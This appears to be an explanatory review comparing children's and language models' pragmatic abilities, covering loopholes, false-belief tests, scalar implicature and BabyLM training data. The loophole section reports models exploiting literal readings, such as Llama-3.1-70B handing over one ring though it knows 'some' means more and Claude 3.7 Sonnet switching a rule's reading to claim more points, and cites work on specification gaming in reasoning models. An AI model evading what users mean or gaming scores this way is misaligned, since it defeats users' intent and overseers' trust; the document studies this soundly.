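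It would also help to vary what the speaker knows, as with the teacher who has marked only half the papers. Kou and colleagues wrote such scenarios and had a panel of annotators check 24 of them. The panel judged "some" misleading whenever the speaker had checked everything and all the objects fitted, and acceptable whenever the speaker had checked only part. With thinking, Qwen3-32B drew the implicature only 4.2 points more often when the speaker had full knowledge than when the speaker had partial knowledge. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the difference was 84.0 points with little thinking and 62.5 with a lot. Children have not been tested on these scenarios, so it is unknown whether an eight-year-old who accepts "Some elephants have trunks" would respond more like Qwen3-32B or gpt-oss-120b.

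## Children and language models on loopholes: understanding a request and evading it

A father tells his child, "You can't have dessert until you eat some beans." The child eats two beans and holds out a hand for a cookie. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Bridgers and colleagues, 2023) uses this story to introduce loopholes. A person who exploits a loophole understands what the speaker wants, but acts on another reading that the words allow.

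A child who eats two beans when his father tells him to eat some has literally complied. He might do the same because he misunderstood and sincerely thought two were enough. To exploit the loophole, he has to know that his father means a proper helping, want to avoid eating one, and notice that a smaller amount also fits his father's words. He also needs a reason not to refuse outright, such as the risk of losing dessert.

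A child who responds literally may therefore have missed the implied meaning, or may have understood it and not wanted to comply. To tell which, researchers have to find out what the child thinks the father wanted.

### The age at which children find loopholes

Family life partly inspired the research. According to Scientific American's *Let Kids Be ‘Little Lawyers’*, Ullman, who also wrote the transparent-bag story, once told his five-year-old to put down a tablet. The child put it down on a table and kept watching videos.

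In *Loopholes, a Window into Value Alignment and the Learning of Meaning*, Bridgers, Schulz and Ullman (2021) surveyed 260 American parents about 425 children aged 3 to 18. The parents reported that 60% of the children used loopholes or had done so in the past. One child who had to hold hands when crossing the road held their own hand.

On average, children started using loopholes at 5.6 years, used them most at 7.4 and stopped at 9.3. But these ages come only from the 62 children who had already stopped. Leaving out teenagers who still used loopholes probably makes the typical stopping age look too young.

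Bridgers and colleagues also asked 55 adults how much trouble a child in a story would get into, on a scale from 0 to 3. The adults expected a loophole to bring 0.65 points less trouble than refusal, and thought the parent would find it funnier. In a pilot, 20 children aged four to ten also expected less trouble for loopholes. Some of the older children could explain why, for example because the girl did "what her mom said but not exactly what her mom meant".

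The group later reported the parent survey and three further studies in *Learning Loopholes*, with 733 participants in total. Children aged five to ten predicted that other children would be more likely to use a loophole when their goals conflicted with their parents'. Scientific American reports that four-year-olds expected as much trouble for a loophole as for disobedience, while children aged five to eight expected less. Children could reliably invent loopholes on request by age eight. Parents first notice loopholes at a younger age, perhaps because a child at home has a strong motive and can wait for a good opportunity.

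Loopholes seem to require theory of mind at least as clearly as irony does. Yet *Exploring Loophole Behavior* (Parece, Bridgers and colleagues, 2024) found no difference between 200 autistic and 200 non-autistic children in how often they used loopholes or how this changed with age. This result adds to doubts about treating autism as a general lack of theory of mind. However, the study relied on parents' reports, and a parent may mistake an honest misunderstanding for a loophole. If autistic children misunderstood requests more often, such mistakes could hide a real difference.

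### Judging a loophole and inventing one

Murthy and colleagues gave children and language models two tasks using the same 12 stories. In one story, Avni's mother tells her that the floor must be clear by the time she returns, then leaves the room. Avni can put her toys away, keep playing, or pile everything on the bed.

In the evaluation task, 78 children aged four to nine (after exclusions) rated how much trouble the character would get into on a four-point scale. They rated loopholes 0.39 points below refusal and 1.82 points above obedience. A child who took the mother's words literally would expect Avni to get into no trouble, since the floor is clear. The large gap between loopholes and obedience is therefore good evidence that the children understood what the mother wanted.

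The smaller gap is harder to interpret because the children may have given Avni credit for following the wording of the request, or just for doing part of what her mother wanted. Researchers could test which explanation is right by adding an ending in which Avni puts away half the toys and leaves the rest on the floor. That would partly satisfy her mother without following the wording.

In the generation task, 60 children aged five to nine had to help a character be "a little tricky". The experimenter first told them three stories with loopholes and explained how each one worked. Of the children's 357 answers, 45% were loopholes, and the proportion rose with age. Eight- and nine-year-olds produced more loopholes than any other kind of answer.

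The researchers reported results for six models: three sizes of Flan-T5, Tk-Instruct, InstructGPT and the GPT-3 model that Kosinski called GPT-3-davinci-003. They also tested GPT-2 but left out its results because it performed too poorly. The two larger Flan-T5 models, InstructGPT and GPT-3 distinguished obedience, loopholes and refusal by how much trouble each would bring, much as the children did.

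The models did worse at inventing loopholes. The middle-sized Flan-T5 could rate them but mostly wrote incoherent or irrelevant answers when asked to invent one. The largest Flan-T5, InstructGPT and GPT-3 came closest to the five-year-olds, and no model approached the eight- and nine-year-olds. Many answers involved hiding, pretending or talking instead of a loophole, as in "Amos tells his mother that he didn't put on his jacket". The two researchers who classified the answers initially agreed on only 62.8% of them, so the exact proportions are uncertain.

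The generation task also placed different demands on children and models. The models saw the three examples without the explanations, because the explanations made the prompts too long for some models and seemed to make answers less coherent in early trials. The researchers chose the instruction to be tricky because young children don't know the word "loophole", but it may also have misled the models, since hiding something is a reasonable response to a request to be sneaky.

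Murthy and colleagues did not claim that models develop as children do. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because the newest model they tested dates from late 2022.

### Asking a model for some of its gold rings

Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, tested whether later models would use loopholes themselves. They told each model that it controlled a robotic system and had, for example, 100 gold rings. It had to keep as many as possible but give rings when asked. A user then asked for "some" rings. Giving several counted as obedience, giving none as refusal, and giving one as a loophole.

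Llama-3.1-70B gave exactly one object in 318 of 480 trials (66%). When the researchers asked it separately whether a user making this request wanted one object or more than one, it answered "more than one" every time, so a general failure to understand the request doesn't explain why it gave only one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also answered the separate question correctly every time, but it usually gave more than one object.

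Claude did use loopholes in a card game. One rule awarded 10 points if a card "is diamond-shaped and has white background or has a letter 'H'", and 90 otherwise. Claude's card was heart-shaped and black, with an H. It earns 10 points if the rule means "(diamond and white) or H", and 90 if it means "diamond and (white or H)". In its written reasoning, Claude first arrived at 10 points, then looked for another valid reading and claimed 90.

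Choi and colleagues also reversed which reading of the rule earned points, so a model that always read it the same way would average 50 out of 100. Claude averaged 69.8 and GPT-4o averaged 55.3. Both models changed their reading to earn more points more often than chance would explain, though far from every time.

These results show that the models could find a convenient reading, but it is less clear that they were evading anyone. The instructions told the model to keep as many rings as possible, so a model giving one ring could have been obeying whoever wrote them. The question about what the user wanted came in a separate prompt that did not mention keeping rings, so a model could answer it correctly without using that knowledge when deciding how many to give. Choi and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning may not explain its behaviour, and they take no position on whether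 models represent other people's intentions.

Neither the price of the objects nor the number available affected how often models used the loophole, which may be a difference from people. Choi and colleagues expected people to be more generous with paper clips than with sports cars, since there is little reason to annoy someone over a paper clip, but they did not test people on this task.

### Satisfying the wording without evading anyone

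AI researchers often say that a system exploits a loophole when it meets a stated goal in a way its designers did not want. Murthy and colleagues argue that this description can be misleading, and compare it to calling a collapsed bridge lazy.

If engineers reward a robot whenever the floor is clear, it might learn to pile toys on the bed, as Avni did. But Avni knows that her mother wants the toys put away, whereas the robot may have learned only that clear floors bring rewards. The engineers, rather than the robot, notice that they rewarded something other than what they wanted.

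This distinction is harder to apply to language models, which can often state what a user wants. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models tasks on which they could score highly by taking unintended actions. Every model took such actions at a non-negligible rate in most of the eight settings. Training models to reason by rewarding successful answers substantially increased the rate. Such training could teach a model which actions score well without making it consider what the user meant, even if it could state the user's meaning when asked.

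Researchers could look for a difference between seeking a loophole and only pursuing a score by changing the instruction but not the scoring. If Avni's mother adds "and don't put anything on the bed", a child looking for a loophole might use the chair instead. A system that only pursued the score might keep using the bed, because that still clears the floor, which is what is scored. A model that switched to the chair would at least be taking the wording into account.

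### Models that judge better than they speak

The gap between rating loopholes and inventing them is part of a wider problem. Sieker and Zarrieß compared judging with producing on three kinds of task:

- **False assumptions:** A good answer to "How old is the current king of France?" points out that there is no king. Models either answered questions with false assumptions or judged whether an answer had rejected the assumption.
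- **Choice of words:** People say "the sun", not "a sun", because there is only one. Models either completed or judged sentences of this kind.
- **Deduction:** Models either supplied a missing colour word so that a conclusion followed from some statements, or judged whether a finished conclusion followed.

The table gives the percentage correct for five of the 14 models, with judging first and producing second. For false assumptions, the researchers had data on only three models, and the figures are for one of two sets of questions.

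| Model | False assumptions | Choice of words | Deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 33 / 2 | 96 / 60 | 56 / 48 |
| LLaMA-8B | 44 / 16 | 32 / 45 | 51 / 3 |
| GPT-4o | 78 / 84 | 92 / 67 | 47 / 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | not tested | 99 / 97 | 41 / 69 |
| GPT-5 | not tested | 86 / 100 | 100 / 100 |

Some of these gaps exaggerate the models' ability to judge. Guessing whether a conclusion followed would be right about half the time, so LLaMA-8B's 51% does not show that it could judge conclusions, whereas it had little chance of guessing the right colour when answering. In the test of false assumptions, the researchers told the judging model which assumption was false, but the answering model had to detect it without help.

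The comparison is fairest for the choice of words, where guessing would give about 50% on both versions. Ten of the 14 models did better at judging than at producing, and the averages across all 14 were about 84% for judging and 68% for producing. Many models tended to write "a" even when "the" was correct, although they could recognise the mistake in a finished sentence. Sieker and Zarrieß suggest that the models may have been copying "a" from earlier in the story.

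The stronger models don't all fit this pattern. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every sentence correctly but scored 86% and 82% when judging them. Claude also scored 5% when judging deductions, mainly because it seldom answered in the required format.

### Why children's judgements are not enough

Children usually understand language before they can produce it. Sieker and Zarrieß cite a study by Bornstein and Hendricks (2012) of more than 100,000 young children in 16 developing countries, in which comprehension typically came first and stayed ahead. Speaking takes planning and memory because a child has to find the words and put them together. The models' difficulty with "the" seems to have a different cause, since they only had to choose between two words supplied in the prompt.

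Judging an answer also differs from understanding it, and children can be worse at judging than at speaking. The Italian children, aged three to five, never used "some" to describe a complete set, yet much older children accept such descriptions from others. Scores for judging what someone else said can therefore underestimate how well a child speaks, though they can overestimate how well a model does.

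This limits what the 86% baseline from the Conversational Violations Test can show. The children picked out bad answers, and the models in Askari and colleagues' study assigned probabilities to answers written by someone else. To compare children and models as speakers, researchers could put the puppets' questions to each group and have adults rate the replies without telling them which came from children.

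Comparing how children and models act would require another test, because understanding a request does not determine how someone will respond to it. Llama-3.1-70B always recognised that "some" meant more than one, but usually gave one object anyway. Researchers could put children in a similar position by giving them ten stickers, telling them to keep as many as possible, and having another child ask for some. Asking children and models afterwards what the other person had wanted would help distinguish a loophole from a misunderstanding.

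## Model training compared with child development: order of abilities and amount of language

Most researchers who compare language models with children test a model after training. They can also test it at several points during training to see whether its abilities appear in the same order as children's. Some developers make this possible by releasing checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals.

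If a model learns during training to answer correctly where Sally will look for her ball before it learns to answer where the ball is, it is probably using a shortcut. The opposite order is expected, but it is weaker evidence that the model learns as children do, because almost any learner will get easy questions right before hard ones.

### Facts of the scene before false beliefs

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, followed seven models through their training. Three were OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters, from a later generation of the family that includes OLMo-1B. Four were Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters. The OLMo 2 models were trained on about 4 to 5 trillion tokens and the Pythia models on about 300 billion.

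The researchers tested Pythia and OLMo 2 models on Trott's 192 passages. In one, David puts wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. Only the two larger OLMo 2 models scored above chance, and only late in training. The largest Pythia model stayed near chance despite being almost as big as the largest OLMo 2 model, and so did the smallest OLMo 2 model, even after 4 trillion tokens. Scoring above chance therefore seems to require both a large model and a lot of training text, although the two families also learned from different kinds of text.

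To check whether the models could follow the story at all, the researchers also asked where the wine was at the start and at the end, who put it in the garage, and who moved it to the fridge. The 13-billion-parameter model generally improved earlier and reached higher scores on these questions than on questions about false beliefs.

The exception was the question about who put the wine in the garage. The model favoured Marta as the answer throughout its training, and rewording the question didn't help. The same bias may explain its correct answers about who moved the wine to the fridge. In principle, a reader needs to know who did what to work out who knows what, so a model that can answer the belief question but not the garage question may have reached its answer without working out who did what.

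The researchers also asked where Marta would look for the wine. Marta moved it, so the answer is always the fridge. But when the sentence began "Marta thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model gave the garage a higher probability. It also gave the garage more probability when David had missed the move, as if his mistaken belief were Marta's. Three-year-olds typically make a different mistake. They answer as if an ignorant character knew what the children themselves know.

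### The effect of "thinks" in larger models

Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, gave the same passages to 17 models from six families. Each additional billion parameters raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5% on average, but larger models improved only on false-belief stories and got worse on true-belief ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from OLMo 2 models after their main training on text. The last row is the average of the four above it.

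| Story | Last sentence | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | "goes to get the wine from the" | 25 | 4 | 54 | 83 |
| False belief | "thinks the wine is in the" | 29 | 56 | 94 | 98 |
| True belief | "goes to get the wine from the" | 77 | 100 | 90 | 75 |
| True belief | "thinks the wine is in the" | 75 | 69 | 19 | 35 |
| All stories | | 52 | 57 | 64 | 73 |

The 13-billion-parameter model was almost perfect on false-belief stories that used the word "thinks". But when David had watched Marta move the wine out of the garage, the same model still answered 81% of the time that he thought it was there.

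Like Trott and colleagues, the researchers attribute this to how people ordinarily use the verb. A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went to the store". Saying "Alex thinks that Bo went to the store" therefore suggests that Bo may not have gone. Listeners draw this inference because the speaker didn't use the stronger word "knows", just as they infer "not all" when a speaker says "some".

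To test whether the verb "thinks" was causing the errors, the researchers measured how the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model differed between matching passages with and without the verb. They then added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, as the model processed a story left out of the calculation. Adding it made the model more accurate on false-belief stories without "thinks", and subtracting it made the model more accurate on true-belief stories with "thinks". This is good evidence that the model's representation of the verb affects its answers.

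Children find false beliefs harder than true ones, and the two smaller OLMo 2 models also scored lower on false beliefs. The two larger models scored lower on true beliefs. Adults also do slightly worse on the true-belief versions of these stories, so the larger models arguably resemble adults more, but the gap between their true-belief and false-belief scores is much wider than in adults.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tested van Duijn's earlier suggestion that instruction tuning resembles upbringing because both reward cooperation. A model that had learned to take another person's perspective should improve on every kind of story. Instruction tuning helped on false-belief stories without "thinks", which narrowed the gap between the two wordings. Training models to reason widened the gap, because they got better at false-belief stories with "thinks" but worse at those without it. These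 models had to complete the sentence immediately, so they may do better when they can write out their reasoning. The researchers concluded that the evidence for the comparison with upbringing was mixed.

### Grammar before false beliefs

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also tracked OLMo 2's grammar, testing whether the model gave the grammatical sentence in a pair the higher probability. The 7-billion-parameter model scored above 80% within 25 billion tokens. It took at least 300 billion tokens, or at least 12 times as many, to stay above chance on the false-belief stories. (The paper's main text gives the ratio as 25, but the percentages printed beside it imply 250.) The grammar score then remained stable, while the false-belief scores continued to fluctuate.

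Like the model, children speak in sentences before they pass false-belief tests, but the gap is much smaller. A child who speaks in sentences at two and a half and passes the tests at five has heard only about twice as much language by the later age. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that several studies indicate children process grammar much as adults do by age five. Many children pass the Sally-Anne test, a false-belief test, at about the same age.

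### What seven correct answers out of eleven can show

Researchers can look for a developmental order in BabyLMs too. *BABYREASONINGBENCH* (Dhole, 2026) turned 19 kinds of test from child psychology into multiple-choice questions. GPT-5.2 wrote one question of each kind and then ten variations on it, and Dhole checked and edited them. Dhole used probability scoring to test two BabyLMs, one trained on 10 million words and the other on 100 million.

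Both models answered seven of the 11 Sally-Anne questions correctly (63.64%). The 95% interval runs from about 35% to 85%, and it should probably be wider because the questions are variations on a single original.

The paper does not state how many choices each question has, so the score expected from guessing is unknown. It makes a large difference:

| Choices per question | Expected from guessing | Chance of 7 or more correct out of 11 |
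|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 27% |
| 3 | 33% | 4% |
| 4 | 25% | 0.8% |

Across all 19 tasks, the smaller model answered 109 of 209 questions correctly and the larger one 112. Both models did about as well as guessing on questions with two choices and about twice as well as guessing on questions with four.

Scores on single tasks are too unstable to establish the order in which abilities develop. On questions about cause and effect, the smaller model got nine right and the larger one only two. Combining the four false-belief tasks gives a steadier result. The smaller model got 27 of 44 right, and the larger one got 33.

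Turning the tests into text also changes how hard they are. Of the false-belief tasks, both models did best on the one based on research with 15-month-olds, but this doesn't show that they learn the infants' skill first. The infants only had to look at a scene, whereas a model has to read a description of it and choose an answer, as it does for the tests designed for older children.

### How many words children hear

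Estimates of children's exposure to language vary widely. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, estimates 100,000 to 1 million words a month, and at most about 30 to 40 million by age three. Bazin and colleagues estimate about 50 million words by age five, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) gives fewer than 100 million by age 13.

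*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) converts models' training text into years of human experience by assuming that a child hears 30,000 words a day, which is near the top of Frank's range. The table uses the same rate and counts each token as one word, though many tokens are only parts of words.

| Training text | Model | Time to hear as much |
|---|---|---|
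| 10 million words | Smaller BabyLMs | 11 months |
| 100 million words | Larger BabyLMs | 9 years |
| 300 billion tokens | Pythia | 27,000 years |
| 3 trillion tokens | OLMo-1B | 274,000 years |
| 5 trillion tokens | OLMo 2 with 13 billion parameters | 457,000 years |

At the lowest rate in Frank's range, each period would be about nine times as long. If Frank's monthly rates continued after age three, a seven-year-old would have heard between 8 and 84 million words. The smaller BabyLMs would then have received about as many words as a child who hears little speech, and the larger ones somewhat more than a child who hears a lot.

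Counting each word once also understates how much text a BabyLM is trained on, because developers usually train it on the same text several times. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) gives the latest BabyLM Challenge limit as 1 billion words counting repeats, or about ten passes through 100 million words. The organisers accept some repetition because people may go on learning from what they remember, but consider hundreds of passes implausible. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers have not justified this assumption about memory, and that an infant hears each sentence only once.

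### Children learn more from later words

Even with equal amounts of language, children and models learn differently. Frank compared how quickly they learn words, using parents' reports on 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Leaving out constants, the formula for a child's chance of saying a particular word is

log odds = child's efficiency + κ × log(age) − word's difficulty

If κ is 1, an hour of speech contributes equally to learning at any age. If κ is higher, children learn more from the same experience as they grow older. Frank's estimates for the five groups of children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. Between the ages of 20 and 22 months, a child's odds of saying a given word would rise by 10% if κ were 1, but would increase to about 2.7 times their earlier level if κ were 10.6.

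Frank also trained small GPT-2 models on up to 24 million words of transcribed speech to children. Their κ stayed near 1, both during a single model's training and across separate models trained on increasingly large samples. The models kept improving with more text, but their learning did not become more efficient.

Children's memory and processing speed improve as they mature, which may explain part of the acceleration. They can also use what they already know to learn more. For example, a child who hears an unfamiliar word can consider what the speaker is probably talking about. If children learn words this way, pragmatic ability is partly a means of learning language, and a comparison based only on the number of words doesn't account for this. Frank cautions that the evidence comes from fitting formulas to parents' reports, so it doesn't establish what causes the acceleration.

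### What a transcript leaves out

A model trained on a transcript of a conversation gets only the words, while a child taking part in the conversation also has a goal, perceives the result and gets feedback on whether a request worked. For example, a child who asks for milk at breakfast and gets juice can see the mistake, still wants the milk and can ask again. The parent may also point to the jug and check that the child is looking at it.

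Bazin and colleagues similarly point out that words from a television may contribute less to a child's development than the same words from a parent who gestures and shares the child's attention. *Baby Scale* (2026) reports on models trained on transcripts of videos recorded with children aged 6 to 36 months. With more text, the models' grammar improved acceptably, but their grasp of meaning and knowledge of the world improved less than in models trained on synthetic text. This might be because young children learn what words mean partly from what they can see.

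Adding pictures or interaction has not yet solved the problem. Gul and colleagues report that no BabyLM trained through interaction had outperformed the entries in the main text competition, and none trained with pictures had beaten the organisers' own models. The interactive models received feedback from another language model, which is a poor substitute for a parent, so these results are weak evidence of how much interaction matters to children.

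The psychologist Alison Gopnik emphasises that children make discoveries of their own, and Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes her view that people go beyond what others have said and "observe the world anew". He also describes an experiment by her team in which four-year-olds saw on-screen machines that lit up for some combinations of blocks but not others. Dhole's benchmark includes a written version of this kind of task, and the two BabyLMs answered seven and eight of its 11 questions correctly. But the written version supplies the evidence, whereas a child playing with a real machine has to decide which blocks to try.

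Gopnik also objects to stories that treat AI as an artificial being with a will of its own, like the golem of Jewish legend. The John Templeton Foundation reports that Gopnik prefers the tale of stone soup, in which a stone seems to make soup but villagers supply the ingredients. For a language model, the ingredients are what people have written and the corrections they have given it. On this view, a model's correct answer about Sally may owe more to what people have written about beliefs than to anything like a child's own discovery of them. This view concerns the source of the model's ability and doesn't rule out good answers or new discoveries.

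### How childlike the training text is

Bazin and colleagues found no agreement on what a developmentally realistic collection of text should contain. In the studies they reviewed, the share of transcribed speech in the training text ranged from none to all. The BabyLM organisers' 100-million-word collection includes 28.4 million words from conversations with children, 25.5 million from children's stories, 21.8 million from film subtitles and 15.3 million from a simplified version of Wikipedia.

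Some of the BabyLM training text is unsuitable for children. Gul and colleagues released a cleaned version after another team found that the text had a higher proportion of toxic and hateful sentences than the training text of larger models such as BERT. These sentences also make it harder to conclude that BabyLMs learn politeness from the way people talk to children.

Bazin and colleagues also make a stronger criticism: if models learned grammar as children do, training them on the kind of language children hear should make more of a difference. GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversations with children scored the same on a grammar test as models trained on that much Wikipedia text. The researchers acknowledge that children in some societies hear little speech addressed to them, but what those children hear is still speech rather than encyclopedia text.

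Their review covers only grammar. Conversation may matter more for pragmatics, and Askari and colleagues found in 2026 that a modest amount of it moderately improved their models' pragmatic performance.

Transcribing real conversations is expensive, so some researchers have asked large models to write them. In Bunzeck and Padovani (2026), *Synthetic Child-Adult Interactions Are Not Developmentally Plausible*, the researchers compared real speech with dialogues that GPT-4 had written for children of four ages. The vocabulary was similar, but the sentences were not:

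| | Real conversations | Synthetic, age 2 | Synthetic, ages 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragments without a verb phrase | 31–46% | 30% | 1–5% |
| Sentences with two or more verb phrases | 9–27% | 51% | 66–83% |

The synthetic speakers also took much longer turns and stayed closer to what the other person had just said. This could affect tests of Grice's maxims. Many good answers in the Conversational Violations Test are fragments, such as "With milk", and a model trained mostly on long, complete sentences might assign them a low probability. It might also overestimate how much cooperative speakers say.

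Bunzeck and Padovani think better training can fix this. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on a small set of real transcripts, and 39% of the utterances it wrote were fragments. This was a pilot study, and they have not yet checked whether the dialogues make sense or suit the child's age.

### Experiments that would be impossible with children

*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* defends BabyLMs as a way to run controlled experiments. The fewer differences there are between models and people, the more likely the results are to apply to people. Dhole compares these experiments to controlled rearing, in which researchers raise animals without a particular kind of experience to find out whether they need it. Researchers couldn't do this to children, but they can train a model twice and leave something out the second time.

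Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest leaving stories like Sally-Anne out of a model's training text. They found no sign of the 192 test passages in OLMo 2's training text, but the passages closely follow a familiar format. If a model that had never seen such stories still attributed false beliefs to characters after the word "thinks", it must have learned to do so from ordinary uses of the verb.

A similar experiment could test the idea that conversation about thoughts helps children understand false beliefs. Researchers could train two models on the same amount of dialogue, but remove all mention of what people think or know from one model's data. At regular checkpoints, they could test both models on the facts of a story and on its characters' beliefs. The belief questions could avoid the word "thinks" by asking only where a character will look.

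If both models learned to predict where a character with a false belief would look, a system that learns from text would not need talk about thoughts to do so. If only the model that had seen such talk succeeded, that would support the idea but wouldn't settle it for children, who can also watch what people do when they are mistaken. Both models might fail, since the models that Rivière and colleagues found to succeed had learned from trillions of tokens.

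## Adults as the reference: a test of flouted maxims, and how current models score

A chatbot has to work out what its users mean, and matching a seven-year-old is a low standard for that. Many researchers therefore compare models with adults, which also lets them use harder tests. In the Conversational Violations Test, a child only has to notice that a reply is odd, while in some tests for adults, participants also have to work out what the speaker meant by it.

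### Why Jane praises the latte

*A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models* (Hu, Floyd and colleagues, 2022) tested seven models on multiple-choice questions that 374 adults had answered. The questions covered deceit, indirect requests, irony, flouted maxims, metaphor, humour and coherence (whether two sentences belong together), with 20 to 40 items on each.

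In one item about maxims, Leslie and Jane are chatting in a coffee shop. Leslie asks who the man was that she saw with Jane last night, and Jane replies, "The latte is unbelievable here." The participant has to choose the reason for Jane's reply:

- Jane does not want to discuss the topic (the correct answer).
- Jane thinks it is the best latte in town (the literal answer).
- The man makes unbelievable lattes (a wrong answer that reuses words from the story).
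- A coffee break is not a good time to discuss men (a non-literal answer, but the wrong one).

Jane's reply works like the colleague's remark about the food at lunch. To choose correctly, a reader has to attribute a wish to Jane. The question makes this easier by asking why she replied this way, which implies that she had a reason, and by listing possible interpretations. A reader who would never have thought of the right one may still recognise it.

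### What models and adults chose in 2022

Hu and colleagues compared the probabilities that each model gave to the answer numbers, and shuffled the answers into five orders so that a preference for one number would not decide the result. The three smallest models did no better than guessing. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 did best, and came close to the adults on some tests. The models did worst on humour, irony and maxims. Even text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline for only 55% of the jokes.

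When adults were wrong, they usually chose the literal answer. Text-davinci-002 made the same kind of mistake, though more often. Two of the smaller models chose the literal answer more often than the correct one, which suggests they could interpret the words but not infer what the speaker meant by them.

The researchers then removed the stories, leaving only the remark, the question and the answers. Both the models and a new group of 30 adults did worse, especially on irony, deceit and maxims. A reader can't tell whether "Oh, it is so pleasant here" is ironic without knowing that two children are fighting in the back of the car. Scores fell less on indirect requests and metaphors. A remark such as "I am getting cold" suggests a request even without a story.

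The models were therefore using the stories, but perhaps not as a person would. When the researchers shuffled the words of each story, the best models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphor. In one story, Dan breaks his mother's vase and tells her that the dog knocked it over. With the words shuffled, a reader can't be sure who broke the vase. But a model could still choose the answer that Dan does not want his mother to be angry with him for breaking it, because that answer fits the words "vase", "breaks" and "mother's". Hu and colleagues expected shuffling to make the test harder for people, but did not check.

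The researchers acknowledge that the models' scores, like OLMo-1B's, could come either from patterns in text or from a rough ability to represent thoughts. The test could not show which, because its items were not designed to require theory of mind.

### Whether adults have one pragmatic ability or several

The adult scores came from a larger study of whether people who are good at understanding one kind of implied meaning are also good at others. For *Three distinct components of pragmatic language use* (2025), Floyd, Jouravlev and colleagues gave 776 adults about eight hours of tests each. The scores fell into three groups, one depending on social conventions, one on knowledge of how the world works, and one on intonation.

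*When it comes to language, context matters* (MIT News) gives indirect requests and irony as examples of the social group. An example of intonation is stressing "black" in "I wanted blue and black socks" to imply that someone forgot the black ones. The researchers found the same three groups in two separate samples, and differences in general intelligence did not explain them.

An overall score on Hu's tests therefore combines abilities that vary separately in adults. It also leaves out another such ability, interpreting intonation, which a written test cannot measure. Two models with the same average could differ in ways that matter to users, for example if one misses hints and the other misunderstands cause and effect.

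These groups describe differences between adults, and models may not divide the same way. Researchers could find out by giving many models the same tests and checking which scores rise and fall together. They would need models from many developers, because versions of one model are likely to share weaknesses.

### Belief and implied meaning in one set of tests

*Comparing Humans and Large Language Models on an Experimental Protocol Inventory* (Jones, Trott and Bergen, 2024) combines tests of belief and of implied meaning in a set called EPITOME and gives adult scores for each. Its main results are for text-davinci-002, which Kosinski called GPT-3-davinci-002. Jones, Trott and Bergen left out models trained on people's preferences because they wanted to know how much a model could learn from language alone.

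| Test | Text-davinci-002 | Adults |
|---|---|---|
| False and true beliefs | 74% | 83% |
| Thoughts about thoughts, up to seven levels | 73% | 84% |
| Characters' feelings in a Hemingway story | 62% | 46% |
| Strange Stories | 83% | 86% |
| Indirect requests | 50% | 63% |
| Scalar implicature with "some" | 25% | 59% |
| Scalar implicature with numbers | 45% | 73% |

The model's lead on the Hemingway story probably comes from reading the plot accurately. It answered every plot question correctly, and the 55 adults who did the same averaged 57% on the questions about feelings, close to the model's 62%.

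The test of indirect requests is the most informative because what the speaker means depends on what the speaker knows. Suppose Jonathan says "It's cold in here" in a room with a broken heater. He may be asking someone to turn the heater on if he doesn't know it's broken, but he is probably just complaining if he does.

Text-davinci-002 treated every remark as a request, so it was right half the time. Adults were right 63% of the time, which was not significantly higher. But adults were less likely to hear a request when the speaker knew about the problem, while the speaker's knowledge had no reliable effect on the model's probabilities.

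The model had similar trouble with "some". In one story, a man orders three pizzas that almost always have cheese in the crust, looks at all three and says that some have cheese in the crust. A listener should infer that at least one doesn't, but the model gave a higher probability to all three having it. Adults tended to make a different mistake, inferring "not all" even when the speaker had looked at only one or two pizzas, perhaps because the wording was ambiguous.

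### Newer models on the same questions

Models have improved a great deal on Hu's items. Sato, Kawano and Yoshino (2025), in *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs*, gave five of the seven tests to GPT-4o and some smaller models. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, gave eight models all seven tests, leaving out five jokes that depended on puns. They turned off the models' built-in reasoning or kept it to a minimum. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the five tests that both studies used.

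| Model | Deceit | Indirect requests | Irony | Maxims | Metaphor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97 | 93 | 69 | 76 | 88 |
| GPT-4o with a summary of Grice's theory | 97 | 95 | 92 | 89 | 96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90 | 95 | 65 | 75 | 78 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93 | 93 | 80 | 85 | 90 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 100 | 97 | 97 | 98 | 98 |

GPT-4o got 94% of the items right when its prompt included the summary of Grice's theory, which Sato and colleagues report is higher than the adults' score. Gemini-3.5-Flash averaged 98% without a summary, so it also beat the adults. But the items had been public for years, so newer models may have seen them during training.

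Some of GPT-4o's improvement with the summary may have come from something other than learning about Grice. The model scored 88% when told to think step by step and 90% when told to follow Grice's theory without being given a summary. It also scored 90% when told to follow a "Distance-Primacy Pragmatic Theory" that the researchers had made up.

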